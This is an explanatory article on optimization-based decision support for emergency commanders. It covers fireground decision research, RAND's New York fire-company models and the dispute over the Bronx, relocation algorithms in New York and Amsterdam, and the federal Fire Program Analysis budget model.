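# Optimization-based decision support for emergency commanders and why adoption often fails

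## Emergency commanders, their decisions and the tools offered to them

Optimization-based decision support for emergencies is software that searches the possible ways of using fire engines, ambulances, aircraft or crews and recommends the one that scores best on a stated measure, such as homes lost or minutes to arrival. It is one kind of decision support tool, a category that includes any tool that gives information, structure or recommendations to the person making a decision. Since the late 1960s, researchers have built optimization tools for city fire departments, ambulance services, coast guards and wildfire agencies. Dispatchers and planners use some of them every day. Officials use others mainly to document choices they have already made, and agencies have abandoned some after years of work. The usefulness of a recommendation depends first on who receives it and how long that person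 has to act.

### Who decides, and how quickly

Wildfire agencies in the United States set out who holds authority at a fire in unusual detail. The National Interagency Fire Center's *Interagency Standards for Fire and Fire Aviation Operations* (2026), the rulebook that the federal fire agencies share, requires every wildfire, whatever its size, to have an incident commander in charge of operations. The first qualified person to arrive takes command and keeps it until someone whose qualifications match the fire's complexity takes over. The commander chooses tactics, orders and releases crews, and is responsible for the safety of everyone on the fire. The simplest fires involve two to six firefighters and usually end within hours, while the most complex need a full management team.

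An agency administrator, also called a line officer, sets the operation's objectives and delegates authority to the commander. On Interior Department land, the administrators are now fire chiefs of the U.S. Wildland Fire Service, which the department created in January 2026. Under the service's *USWFS Authorities/Actions* (2026), they may delegate the power to order crews and spend money only to a qualified incident commander or a fire duty officer. Administrators also approve a written decision for any fire that escapes the first response, and they normally have to reassess that decision every 1 to 14 days.

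Dispatchers sit in a control room and assign vehicles or crews to emergencies. A wildfire dispatcher sends the first crews according to a response plan that fire managers approved beforehand, so part of the decision is made before the call. Ten regional coordination centers above the local dispatch centers move crews between localities, and a national center in Boise, Idaho, moves them between regions. When several agencies are competing for scarce crews, administrators can activate a multi-agency coordinating group, whose members have authority to rank the fires and commit their agencies' crews and money. The group takes over the hardest allocation choices from the dispatchers but does not direct anyone on the fireline.

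The time available for a decision varies widely among these people. A dispatcher may have seconds, and a commander outside a burning building often has less than a minute. Large wildfires allow more time. *Modeling Wildfire Incident Complexity Dynamics* (Thompson, 2013) examined 1,339 fires that the US Forest Service managed between 2002 and 2011 and found that they took 23 days on average to contain. Thompson treats such a fire as a series of daily decisions, where the weather and the limited effect of firefighting together determine the next day's problem. Regional officials must also decide how many crews to hold back for fires that have not started. Requests for extra money before a dangerous period go through several officials, and the Forest Service's procedure gives them 48 hours at each main stage of review. Legislators and agency headquarters decide over years how many crews, stations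 and aircraft exist. A calculation that takes ten minutes is therefore too slow for the dispatcher but more than fast enough for most of the others.

Countries divide incident command differently. In Norway, a police officer has overall command of an incident, while an ambulance commander and a physician jointly direct the medical response, according to *A retrospective observational study of medical incident command and decision-making*, a paper on the 2011 Oslo bombing. A tool designed for "the commander" may therefore have three users with different responsibilities.

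### How experienced commanders choose

The textbook method for making a decision is to list the options, choose and weight the criteria, rate every option and pick the one with the highest score. In 1985, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, working under a US Army contract, set out to learn how fire officers decide when there is no time for this. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988) reports their interviews with 26 officers who averaged 23 years of experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and, at each point where another action had been possible, asked what the officer had noticed and considered.

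The interviews yielded 156 decision points. At 127 of them, the officer recognized the situation as typical and took the action that typically goes with it. The interviewers could identify more than one option in the officer's thinking at only 28. The researchers had expected officers under pressure to compare just two options and had considered that hypothesis radical, but at most points they found no comparison at all. Officers made 78 percent of the decisions in under a minute and rarely thought of themselves as having made a decision.

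The recognition-primed decision model came from these accounts. Its central claim is that, with experience, the first action a person considers can be a workable one. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, describes three levels. At the simplest level, the commander sees a familiar pattern and acts. For example, an officer takes a hose into a burning house because attacking from outside would drive the fire deeper in. The second level begins when events do not fit the pattern. One officer in the 1985 interviews aimed water at what seemed to be the heart of a house fire, but it had little effect. The house was growing very hot and very quiet. The officer could not explain this but ordered the crew out, and within a minute the floor collapsed above the fire, which had been in the basement.

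At the third level, the commander tests an action by imagining it. In one rescue on a highway overpass, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down on the supports of a road sign. The officer in charge first considered the standard harness, pictured the crew turning her over to fasten it, and rejected it as too dangerous. A second kind of strap had the same problem, and the officer couldn't think of a simple enough way to use it differently. The officer then thought of a ladder belt, which buckles from behind, and ordered it. This took less than a minute, and the officer never compared two options side by side.

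The belt was made for firefighters in heavy coats, so the woman slipped through it as the crew lowered her and fell into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. Afterwards the officer realized that a plain rope around her wrists would have been better. Klein states that the method finds the first option that will do and does not look for the best one. A computer could, in principle, help by searching further.

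The fireground study has limits that matter for anyone designing such a computer. The officers were recalling events, some from more than five years earlier, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives that made a moment count as a decision point. Klein and colleagues did not formally test whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. They also studied how officers decided without grading the decisions, so the figure of 127 does not measure success. They presented the model as a hypothesis drawn from the interviews.

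Later work also supports it. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) coded first-person video from British fire incidents and used the footage to guide participants' recollection, which reduced the dependence on memory. They found that decisions departed markedly from the models behind official guidance. *Understanding pre-hospital blood transfusion decision-making for injured patients*, an interview study from 2023, describes the same reliance on familiar cues among clinicians who treat casualties before they reach hospital. It also cites research on anaesthetists with difficult airway cases, in which 91 percent of decisions fitted the model.

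Commanders can only recognize what to do if they have experience of similar incidents, though. Three of the incidents in the 1985 study came from one fire at an oil pumping station, fought by fire companies from six small towns. None of their officers had seen anything like it. They argued over options, made little progress for two days and took the third day off to plan. The fire lasted a week, and the turning point came when they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do.

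MacGregor and González-Cabán (2008), in *Decision Modeling for Analyzing Fire Action Outcomes*, reconstructed two large California wildfires and concluded that decisions in the early attack differ fundamentally from those a management team makes several days later. For the Old Fire of 2003, officials had made some of the important decisions before the fire began, in plans for such an event.

Based on their interviews, Klein and colleagues predicted that people under time pressure would ignore software aids that offer options, or perform worse with them, while aids that improve a commander's grasp of the situation would help. They did not test any software. Their evidence also comes mostly from experts who had about a minute to decide, so it is much less relevant to a regional group that has a morning to rank a dozen fires.

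### What an optimization model computes

An optimization model consists of decisions, an objective and constraints. The decisions are what someone can choose, such as which fire each crew goes to. The objective is the quantity to minimize or maximize, such as acres burned or late arrivals. The constraints are limits that every plan must respect, such as that a crew must rest and cannot be in two places at once. Some constraints come from official rules, which require a crew in the national reserve to be able to set off for a new assignment in less than two hours and to have at least seven days left of its 14-day rotation. If X is the set of plans that satisfy the constraints and L(x) is the loss under plan x, solving the model means finding the x in X with the smallest L(x).

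Using a computer for this is attractive because there are so many possible plans. Ten crews can be assigned to three fires in 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, different ways, without considering when each crew should leave. An experienced officer will quickly find a workable assignment but cannot check all the others.

But the search can produce good recommendations only if the objective includes what matters to the commander. One officer in the fireground study feared that leaking gas would start fires in nearby houses and had to decide whether to break into an empty one. The officer chose not to because of the public's image of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". A model that counts only houses would leave out this concern, so its recommendation would look wrong to the officer, and the software could not show why.

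Many tools in emergency work do not optimize anything. A predictive tool estimates what is likely to happen, such as where a fire will spread by evening or how long an ambulance will take to cross town. A prescriptive tool recommends what to do about it. MacGregor and González-Cabán similarly distinguish descriptive theories of decision-making, which explain what people do, from prescriptive ones, which set out what people should do. The two kinds of tool fail differently. With a prediction, the commander still has to work out the response and may notice while doing so that the forecast looks odd. A prescriptive tool usually relies on predictions too, but the commander may see its recommendation without the doubts about those predictions.

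For example, a commander may face two fires, A and B, that both threaten homes. The commander can send every crew to A or split the crews between the two fires. The result depends on the wind.

| Plan | Homes lost in a west wind (70% likely) | Homes lost in a north wind (30% likely) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crew to fire A | 0 | 200 | 60 |
| Split the crews | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the designers have the software plan only for the most likely wind, it compares a loss of 0 homes with a loss of 40, recommends sending every crew to fire A, and shows a predicted loss of zero. The output omits the 200 homes that would be lost under the less likely wind. If the designers instead have the software weigh each outcome by its probability, sending every crew to fire A has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 200 = 60 homes, against 40 for splitting the crews, so it recommends the split.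 Both calculations are correct, but they treat uncertainty differently, and a commander can't see that difference on the screen unless the designers chose to show it.

Both plans lose 40 homes on average when the chance of a north wind is 20 percent. So the commander needs only some confidence about whether the chance is above or below 20 percent, rather than a precise forecast.

Planning for the worst case is a common alternative, and in this example it also favors splitting the crews, but it can mislead in other conditions. If the chance of a north wind were 5 percent, sending every crew to fire A would lose only 10 homes on average, yet a planner who considered only the worst outcome would still split the crews and lose 40. MacGregor and González-Cabán found that the choice of worst case dramatically affected later decisions about large fires, and that fire managers had no standard way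 to construct one. Expected loss is not the only defensible objective either, since an administrator might accept a higher average loss to avoid any chance of losing 200 homes in a day. Under the wildfire rules, that value judgment belongs to the official who sets objectives, but a programmer who writes the objective into the software has already made part of it.

The example also shows the difference between a good decision and a good result. Decision quality means how well a choice fits the decision-maker's goals and the information available at the time. By that standard, splitting the crews was right on all ten days if the goal was to lose as few homes as possible on average. But on the seven days in ten when the wind blows from the west, the split loses 40 homes that the other plan would have saved, so anyone who judges it by the outcome will call it a mistake.

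### Four questions about any tool

Whether a tool "works" is really several questions, and evidence on one of them often gets quoted as an answer to another.

Adoption means regular use of a tool in real decisions. An agency can buy software, or order its staff to open it, without achieving adoption. Federal rules require agencies to publish a decision in the Wildland Fire Decision Support System, their shared planning and documentation software, for every fire that escapes initial attack. Login counts for that system therefore mostly measure compliance with the rule, and researchers have found evidence that some use of the system left decisions unchanged.

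Compliance is the share of a tool's recommendations that people carry out, and an override is a decision that departs from a recommendation. The measure suits prescriptive tools but not tools such as a map of likely fire spread, which makes no recommendations.

Dispatchers can follow most of a tool's recommendations even when the tool changes almost none of their decisions. For example, suppose software recommends an ambulance for each of 100 calls. The dispatcher accepts 95 of the recommendations but would have sent the same ambulance in 93 of those cases anyway. Compliance is 95 percent, but the software has changed only two decisions. To discover this, a researcher needs to know what the dispatcher would have done without the software, which ordinary dispatch records do not contain.

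A tool can change a commander's decision for the worse. If a commander who would have split the crews instead follows the software that plans for the most likely wind, the expected loss rises from 40 homes to 60. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, suggest that this is a realistic danger. A single fire would not expose the fault, because the bad advice gives the better result seven times in ten. Researchers have to compare many similar incidents or simulate them, because no agency can fight the same fire both with and without the tool.

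## The RAND models for New York City's fire companies

Between 1963 and 1968, fire alarms in New York City rose from 116,000 to 227,000 a year while the Fire Department's resources stayed almost constant. Some fire companies, each a crew with one engine or one ladder truck, answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, or nearly one an hour. Mayor John Lindsay's budget director, Frederick Hayes, turned to the RAND Corporation, a California research organization known for its military studies, for help with problems of this kind. The city and RAND founded the New York City-RAND Institute, whose Fire Project ran from January 1968 until the institute closed in September 1975. Green and Kolesar (2004) recount this history in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, partly firsthand because Kolesar belonged to the team.

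Lindsay had hired RAND without consulting the city's agencies, and some officials thought the researchers were City Hall spies. But the fire chief, John O'Hagan, saw them as allies for changes he already wanted. A parallel project with the police had no such ally, and senior police commanders never seriously considered its plans for matching patrol shifts to demand. The fire team rode to fires, slept in firehouses and sat beside the dispatchers. It also spent months repairing punch cards that held five years of alarm records nobody had analyzed. The department had wanted a modern replacement for its telegraph system, which dated from the days of horse-drawn engines. The researchers persuaded it that how it placed and dispatched companies needed study too.

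Testing new rules on real fires would have been expensive or dangerous, so the team began with a computer simulation of the department. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) describes the simulation, which helped explain a puzzle in the Bronx. In 1967 the department had put a new company, Engine 85, into the firehouse of the overworked Engine 82, expecting to halve Engine 82's workload. A year later they were the two busiest engines in the city. *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, Wolfe's defense of O'Hagan against a later book, quotes RAND's explanation. Dispatchers sent three engines to an alarm if three were free but made do with one if necessary, so Engine 85 mostly went along as an unneeded second or third engine to trash fires and false alarms. The remedy, called adaptive response, was to send fewer companies at first to alarms that were unlikely to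 be serious.

### How travel distance depends on the number of companies

Kolesar had studied under Bernard Koopman, who developed a wartime theory of search (covered later with the Coast Guard's tools). Kolesar wondered whether fire protection had a similarly simple law. Edward Blum, the project leader, immediately said that response distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of companies, because "distance is the square root of area", but testing the idea took months.

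The reasoning is geometric. If n available companies are spread over an area A, each covers a patch of size A/n. Shrinking a patch to a quarter of its area halves every distance inside it. The average distance D from an alarm to the nearest available company is therefore roughly

D = k√(A/n),

where k is a constant that reflects the street layout and the way the companies are spread. Going from 16 available companies to 9 multiplies the distance by √(16/9), or 4/3, so the trip becomes a third longer. The effect is the same whether the city has closed seven companies or all seven are out at other fires.

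The number of free companies changes from minute to minute, so an exact calculation of distance would need the probability of every possible number. Kolesar and Blum showed that using the average number available gives a good approximation. Planners can estimate that average by multiplying the alarm rate by the company-hours a typical alarm uses and subtracting the result from the number of companies stationed in the area. The approximation works well when availability is steady. If 9 companies are free half the time and 11 the other half, the estimated distance is less than half a percent too low. If 4 are free half the time and 16 the other half, the average is still 10, but the estimate is about 16 percent too low. Such swings were a concern in the Bronx, where about half the companies were typically busy at eight o'clock on a summer evening, so planners had to treat peak hours separately.

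Nobody in the department knew how fast fire engines traveled, so the team asked crews to time their runs. The firefighters' union resisted at first, and some stopwatches were thrown against firehouse walls. The resulting formula treats a short trip as acceleration followed by braking, which takes 2√(D/a) for a distance D and an acceleration a. On a longer trip, the engine reaches a cruising speed v, and the time is v/a + D/v. Doubling the distance of a very short trip adds only about 41 percent to the travel time.

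The law also reveals a conflict between two reasonable objectives, minimizing the average distance over all alarms and equalizing distances across districts. Planners achieve the first by minimizing the sum of each district's alarm rate times √(A/n). For districts of equal area, the solution allocates available companies in proportion to the alarm rate raised to the power 2/3. A district with eight times as many alarms as another therefore gets four times as many available companies, and its residents are half as far from a free one. A planner who wanted equal distances would take companies away from the busier district.

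Kenneth Rider, another team member, built a model around this choice. A single adjustable number moved the objective between minimizing the citywide average travel time and equalizing travel times across regions, so fire chiefs could compare a range of allocations before choosing one. RAND's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* (1974) notes that the model needs very little data but cannot evaluate specific locations.

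### Choosing which firehouses to close

The firehouse-siting model, finished in 1975, evaluated specific locations and was the simplest and most lastingly influential of the team's models. An analyst starts with a computerized map of every alarm box and firehouse in a region. The program calculates the travel time to each box, assuming all companies are in their firehouses, and weights the boxes by their number of past alarms. The analyst then removes a firehouse, has the program reassign its boxes to the remaining companies, and compares the average travel times before and after. Repeating this for each candidate shows which closure would increase average travel time the least.

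The first closures predated this model and relied on the square-root law. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, which the team published in 1975, reports that in November 1972 the department disbanded six of its 375 companies, permanently moved seven others and introduced adaptive response in the areas with the most fires. The team's application for a professional prize put the savings at $5 million a year, on an operating budget of $375 million. The project cost the city about $500,000 a year, less than the cost of a single fire company.

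The city's finances then collapsed, and from 1974 the mayor's office explicitly asked for more closures. By 1978 the department had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded 10 of the companies. Green and Kolesar write that the models were influential but that other considerations, "some overtly political", also mattered. The union and the affected neighborhoods sued, and the analysis helped the city win.

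The researchers also drew up several staffing plans to put more companies on duty in the evening, when both real fires and false alarms peaked sharply. The union defeated all of them, and the department kept the same number of companies on duty all day. The department therefore adopted RAND's advice on where to cut, but not its advice on when firefighters should work.

Other cities took up the models too. *Implementation of Emergency Service Deployment Models in Operating Agencies* (Chaiken, 1977) followed six RAND models for emergency services for 18 months after their release. The number of agencies that acquired each model ranged from zero to 39. Over half of those agencies used the models they acquired, and for all but one model, nearly all the users changed their operations as a result. Use and operational change are better measures of adoption than the number of copies distributed,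 though they don't show whether the changes were good.

New York was still using an updated siting model in 2003, when Mayor Michael Bloomberg closed six firehouses. The fire commissioner told the City Council that three months of data had confirmed the model's prediction that the closures would cause no material loss of protection. But when Green and Kolesar interviewed the department's planners, they found that nobody running the model had training in the field. The program could no longer weight travel times by the number of alarms, and no one understood the old code well enough to restore this function, so the staff made rough corrections by hand.

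The missing weights could matter a great deal. Suppose a closure adds 60 seconds at one box with 100 alarms a year and nothing at nine boxes with one alarm a year each. The unweighted average rises by 6 seconds, but the average caller waits about 55 seconds longer.

### The dispute over the burning neighborhoods

During the 1970s, fire and abandonment destroyed much of the South Bronx and other poor districts. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, two urban epidemiologists, blamed the fire-service cuts. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), an excerpt from their 1998 book, describes how they think the models caused the damage. RAND sorted neighborhoods into seven hazard classes and tried to equalize response times within each class, so areas with faster than average response lost companies. But the department had put many companies in those areas because they had so many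 serious fires. The Wallaces argue that with fewer companies, fires grew larger, emptied buildings and spread decay to surrounding blocks, in what they call a contagious process.

The Wallaces also attack the data. RAND timed about 2,000 responses by 15 units, of which 11 were in Lower Manhattan and none was an engine. Wolfe answers that the engines had no odometers that measured tenths of a mile, that RAND avoided burdening the busiest companies, and that GPS data later confirmed the response-time study. This defends the travel formula reasonably well, but the Wallaces' more important complaint is that the planners used average and peak-average availability, and never the smallest number of companies that might be free on a bad night.

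The Wallaces also charge that the closures were part of a deliberate policy of withdrawing services from poor neighborhoods, which its advocate, the housing official Roger Starr, called planned shrinkage. Their evidence of intent is weaker than their evidence about the models. By their own account, Starr's ideas became city policy in 1976, more than three years after the first closures, and they infer that the city had been practicing planned shrinkage before it became policy.

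In 1980 the Wallaces took their case to the journal *Management Science*. *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models* responds to an article by Chaiken on the spread of the models and questions the "professional responsibility and competence" of the RAND team and its whole field. In *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues (1980) objected that the Wallaces were repeating allegations they had made for more than three years, and that Chaiken's article barely mentioned New York. Wolfe, citing the same journal, adds that the Wallaces' work had projected 340 fire deaths for 1976, when 289 people died. Wolfe also reports that deaths per structural fire fell from 0.0061 in 1958–1971 to 0.0054 in 1972–1978.

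Neither figure disproves the charge. The closures could have done harm even if the projection was too high. If slower responses let fire spread from building to building, fires and deaths would both rise, so the number of deaths per fire could stay flat or fall.

The borough figures have a similar weakness. Wolfe counts ten companies opened and five disbanded in the Bronx between 1965 and 1977, a net gain of five, but that period includes the late 1960s, when the department added companies in poor neighborhoods to relieve overworked crews. The department disbanded or moved ten of the city's twelve such backup companies in 1972 and 1974. It partly compensated by, for example, keeping six firefighters instead of five on 32 companies in poor neighborhoods.

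The timing of the fires fits poorly with the strongest version of the accusation. Alarms had nearly doubled before RAND recommended anything. Structural fires rose from 47,492 in 1969 to a peak of 56,810 in 1976, then fell to 44,670 by 1978, even though the city had closed two dozen company locations by then. However, hundreds of thousands of residents left the city during the decade and many buildings had already burned, so the decline does not prove that the closures were harmless.

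The journalist Joe Flood revived the accusation for a wide audience in *Why the Bronx Burned* (2010). He writes that RAND recommended closing 13 companies in 1972 and opening seven. These figures match the team's own if each of the seven relocated companies counts as both a closure and an opening. Penguin Random House, which published Flood's book, goes further in *A revealing account of the first time computer modeling met City Hall* and attributes the displacement of more than 600,000 people entirely to cuts based on the models.

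In *Born in Flames*, a more recent history, Bench Ansfield argues that landlords had run-down buildings set on fire because state-sponsored fire insurance made the buildings worth more burned than rented. *The Burning of the Bronx*, a review of the book in Metropolitics, cites Ansfield's findings that the city had 13,752 verified structural arsons in 1976, about a quarter of all structural fires that year, and that public housing largely escaped the fires. Public housing had the same fire companies as the tenements around it, which suggests that ownership mattered more than fire protection, though the projects were also often built of less flammable materials.

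The arson figure is disputed. Wolfe reports that marshals found only 3,600 to 4,600 arsons a year among the fires they investigated, while a fire chief estimated in 1977 that arson accounted for 25 to 40 percent of structural fires.

The closures therefore cannot have started the fire wave, and arson explains much of it. But the closures may still have made individual fires worse. To find out how much, researchers would have to compare neighborhoods that lost a company with similar ones that kept theirs.

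### What response time leaves out

RAND measured response time from when the truck left the firehouse until it reached the alarm box. A resident also had to wait for someone to notice and report the fire, and then for the dispatchers, who could take five minutes or more to send anyone on peak evenings. The Wallaces estimated that another two to ten minutes passed between the truck's arrival and the first water reaching the fire, and that this took longer in a crowded tenement than in a one-family house.

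Response time also doesn't reflect cuts in crew size. According to Wolfe's figures, the department's workforce shrank by 19 percent during the fiscal crisis, but the number of companies fell by only 7 percent. A truck with fewer firefighters arrives just as quickly, so most of that reduction would not appear in any of the travel models.

The team knew that response time was a substitute for deaths and damage. Carter and Ignall had discussed in 1970 how far such internal measures could stand in for those outcomes. In 1972 or 1973, according to the Wallaces, Ignall asked in a memo what a minute of response time was worth and proposed comparing travel distance with the damage recorded in fire reports. He listed the obstacles: people discover some fires late, some fires grow much faster than others, and companies don't always set out from their firehouses.

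RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), published after most of the closures, compares fire damage with the distance fire companies traveled. It covers 115,000 structural fires from 1968 to 1970 and counts a fire as serious if it destroyed more than 15 percent of the building's contents. Between 3 and 7 percent of fires were already serious when the dispatcher sent the first truck. The share that was serious on arrival rose with distance in nine of the ten cases, typically by about 5 percent per mile in frame and other nonfireproof buildings. Shorter trips therefore helped, but the study measured damage only on arrival, so it cannot show what a slower response did to the rest of the building or the house next door.

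English statistics show that other influences can outweigh response time. The UK government's *Fire Incidents Response Times* (2013) reports that average response times to building fires rose by a minute and a half, or 25 percent, in the ten years to 2012–13. Over the same decade, fire deaths fell by 35 percent and the average area damaged in a dwelling fire fell by 28 percent, which the report attributes to fire safety and prevention. Deaths might have fallen further with faster crews, but an official who watched only response times would have thought the service was getting worse.

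Response time is a fair guide for choosing between two sites in one district, where the buildings and residents are much the same. It is much less reliable for deciding which of two very different neighborhoods should lose a company, but New York used it for that too.

### Moving companies into empty firehouses

A large fire can empty every firehouse for miles around. Fire departments then move idle companies into some of the empty houses until the fire is over, and New York had to do this about ten times a day. *An Algorithm for the Dynamic Relocation of Fire Companies* (Kolesar and Walker, 1974) explains that the department used a list of preplanned moves. Its designers had assumed that only one fire would be burning at a time, so the plan failed when dispatchers needed it most, on busy nights.

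Their replacement tracked every fire in progress and every company's location. It divided the city into neighborhoods, grouping places that shared the same closest firehouses, and treated a neighborhood as uncovered when all of those houses were empty. The program then looked for the moves with the lowest total penalty that would put at least one company back within reach of every neighborhood. Computers of the time could not solve the problem exactly in a reasonable time, so Kolesar and Walker split it into two stages and used a heuristic, a procedure that finds good plans without guaranteeing the best one. In simulation it clearly improved on the existing methods, particularly in a crisis. Management Science rejected the paper after one referee complained that it contained "not a single lemma or theorem", but it later won a major prize.

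The department built the algorithm into its new computer system by 1975, and in the peak years it suggested moves many times a day. Dispatchers consulted it less often as alarms declined. On September 11, 2001, more than 200 companies, about half the city's total, went to the World Trade Center, and chiefs used the algorithm to help them reposition several dozen of the rest. Green and Kolesar report that protection elsewhere stayed adequate and credit the chiefs' judgment along with the software. After the attacks, the department wanted to extend the tool so that a chief or dispatcher could propose a move and see its expected effect on response times.

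In *Fire truck relocation during major incidents*, Usanov, Legemaate and colleagues write that they know of no other fire department that has adopted the algorithm. They suggest three reasons: the costs attached to each move are hard to explain to practitioners, some of the assumptions suit New York's street grid, and users can't control how many companies move. Relocation is also a nuisance for the crews. In *The How and Why of Relocations*, written with a fellow New York dispatcher, Daskal says that firefighters who meet a dispatcher for the first time often ask, "Why do we relocate so much?"

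Usanov and colleagues designed a new method for the Amsterdam fire service, which covers about a million people from 19 stations. Its dispatchers usually made one move after a major incident, sending an idle truck to the empty station closest to the fire. They told the researchers that any new method had to be simple and easy to explain, and that it should make few moves and let dispatchers control how many.

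The new method requires every location to have a truck at one of its n closest stations, with n starting at 3. If there are too few trucks to manage this, n goes up by one until a plan exists. Among the plans that pass, the program maximizes

W × (gain in coverage) − (1 − W) × (number of moves).

The gain in coverage is the usual demand around the stations that receive trucks, minus the demand around any stations left empty. The user sets W, a number between 0 and 1. An extra move is worthwhile only if it gains more than (1 − W)/W in coverage, so when W is low, trucks stay at their own stations unless the coverage rule requires a move. A second calculation assigns trucks to stations so that the longest drive is as short as possible. A modern solver finds the exact answer in seconds.

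The researchers simulated 200 years of incidents using ten years of Amsterdam records and compared four policies. They set W low enough that the new method made only the required moves. The results cover only the incidents where the choice of policy changed the response time, so the differences look larger than they would across all incidents.

| Relocation policy | Average response time | Late arrivals |
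|---|---|---|
| New method | 413 seconds | 32.2% |
| Kolesar-Walker, adapted | 417 seconds | 32.7% |
| Amsterdam's existing practice | 466 seconds | 45.3% |
| No relocation | 511 seconds | 56.1% |

Both algorithms did much better than the existing practice, and their results differed by only four seconds. In this test, Amsterdam's dispatchers could have used a method they could explain and control without losing any performance. The simulation somewhat overstates the benefit of relocation because it assumes a truck reaches its new station the moment it is assigned there. A real truck could still be on its way when the next call came in.

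## Fire Program Analysis, the US firefighting budget model abandoned in 2014

New York's siting model compared firehouses within one city department. Fire Program Analysis (FPA) was a similar effort for all federal wildland firefighting, and was intended to determine how many crews, engines and aircraft to fund and where to station them. Five agencies shared that work but budgeted for it separately: the Forest Service, in the Department of Agriculture, and the Bureau of Land Management, National Park Service, Fish and Wildlife Service and Bureau of Indian Affairs, all in the Department of the Interior.

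The agencies used different methods. According to Booz Allen Hamilton's *Fire Program Analysis (FPA) Business Process Review and Technical Review* (2012), an outside assessment that the agencies commissioned, the Forest Service and two of the Interior bureaus looked for the program with the lowest combined cost of firefighting and fire damage. The Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service, which often want fire for ecological reasons, calculated the staff they needed to stop 95 percent of the fires they chose to suppress.

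In October 2001, congressional appropriators told the two departments to build a common system for calculating readiness. The system had to account for firefighters shared with the states and for the value of what might burn. The following July, a House committee worried that a complex system would be expensive and take many years, and asked for a limited one by the end of fiscal year 2004. Lueders, Phipps and colleagues (2006) quote both instructions in *Management Review Team Report of the Fire Program Analysis (FPA) Preparedness Module*.

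*Wildland Fire Management* (2008), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the objectives the agencies adopted for Fire Program Analysis. The most demanding was to identify the most cost-effective mix and location of firefighters, engines, aircraft and other equipment for any given budget. The system also had to ignore agency boundaries and weigh firefighting against fuel reduction, the thinning or deliberate burning of vegetation before a wildfire reaches it.

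FPA served planners, who work on a federal budget cycle that starts about two years before the money becomes available. No incident commander would have used the system during a fire. But commanders can only order crews and aircraft that exist, and those stationed nearby arrive first, so a planning error could limit a commander's options years later.

### The 2004 optimization model

The agencies started work in 2002 and finished the first part in October 2004, just after the committee's deadline. This part dealt with initial attack, the first response to a new fire. The agencies divided the country into fire planning units, eventually 139, many of which combined land from several agencies. Officials in each unit weighted every acre by how important it was to protect. Land where houses meet wild vegetation got a weight of 1.0, and other land got proportionately less.

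The model then took a list of fires for one season, with the date, location and spread rate of each. It chose which assets to station at each base and which to send to each fire. It split the first 18 hours of a fire into eight intervals and looked for the best one for containing it. If containing the fire was not worthwhile in any interval, the model assigned no assets and recorded the area that would burn in 18 hours. The objective was to maximize "weighted acres managed", which broadly meant the acres saved from harmful fire, each multiplied by its weight, plus some credit for beneficial fires that managers let burn.

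Each unit solved this problem at five spending levels: its baseline cost, and 2.5 and 5 percent above and below it. If W<sub>i</sub>(b) is the best score that unit i can achieve by spending b, a second model at headquarters chose one level for each unit to maximize

W<sub>1</sub>(b<sub>1</sub>) + W<sub>2</sub>(b<sub>2</sub>) + … + W<sub>n</sub>(b<sub>n</sub>),

while keeping total spending within the national budget. Money would go to the units where it raised the score most.

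This only works if a point represents the same value in every unit, which the weights did not guarantee. Suppose two units have identical houses and forests, but officials in one give forest a weight of 0.5 and officials in the other give it 0.1. Saving 1,000 acres of forest earns 500 points in the first unit and 100 in the second, so the first looks like a much better investment. Some officials told GAO that units had weighted similar resources very differently. Others complained that a small change in the budget could make the model recommend moving large numbers of assets.

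### What the reviewers found

Nearly every planning unit had submitted results by February 2006. By then the agencies had commissioned two reviews. Five government scientists, including Forest Service fire researcher Mark Finney, reported in January 2006. A team of managers led by Lueders and Phipps reported in March and attached the scientists' report.

The scientists' most serious criticism concerned the single fire season the software used. It generated 99 random seasons, ranked them by the sum of their fires' spread rates and picked the middle one. But that sum does not reflect how many fires burn at once, and simultaneous fires cause most escapes. A season with ten fires on ten different days ranks the same as a season with ten similar fires on one day. A unit with enough crews for three fires a day could contain all ten in the first season and only three in the second.

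The model also assumed perfect knowledge of the fire season it was given. Before it assigned any engines, its input included the location and spread rate of every fire that would start that day, which no dispatcher has. (Current models that assign crews to large fires also assume that fire spread is known.) The science reviewers wanted the agencies to test each plan against many seasons, but a single run could take 10 to 20 hours, and the managers calculated that proper testing might require hundreds of runs.

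The model's objective caused a different problem. In practice, the agencies try to contain every fire while it is small, and they succeed with 96 to 98 percent of them. The model produced far more escaped fires, partly because its objective did not reward containing more of them. The reviewers noticed that escapes could even increase when the budget increased.

For example, suppose a unit faces five small fires in low-value brush and one large fire near homes. Containing each small fire takes one crew and saves 2 weighted acres, while containing the large fire takes eight crews and saves 100. With five crews, the best plan is to contain the small fires and let the large one escape. With eight, it is to contain the large fire and let the five small ones escape. The larger budget raises the score from 10 to 100, but a fire manager judged on escapes would see a worse result.

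The second plan is clearly better by the model's own objective, but that objective was incomplete because the model stopped counting after 18 hours. It recorded an unattacked small fire at its size at 18 hours, even if the fire might burn for weeks and reach a town. The model therefore undervalued attacking small fires, and fire managers were right to distrust it on this point.

The reviewers also suspected that the simulated fires grew too fast. The model assumed hot afternoon conditions for all 18 hours and did not account for crews slowing a fire before they surround it. A planning model used in Ontario halves the peak growth rate and treats a fire as contained once crews have built line along 40 percent of its edge. But too many simulated fires escaped in regions with very different vegetation and weather, so the reviewers doubted that growth rates alone explained the problem.

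Some of the errors were simple accounting mistakes. If the best plans for four neighboring units all included the same airtanker at Durango, Colorado, the model counted its $450,000 fixed cost four times.

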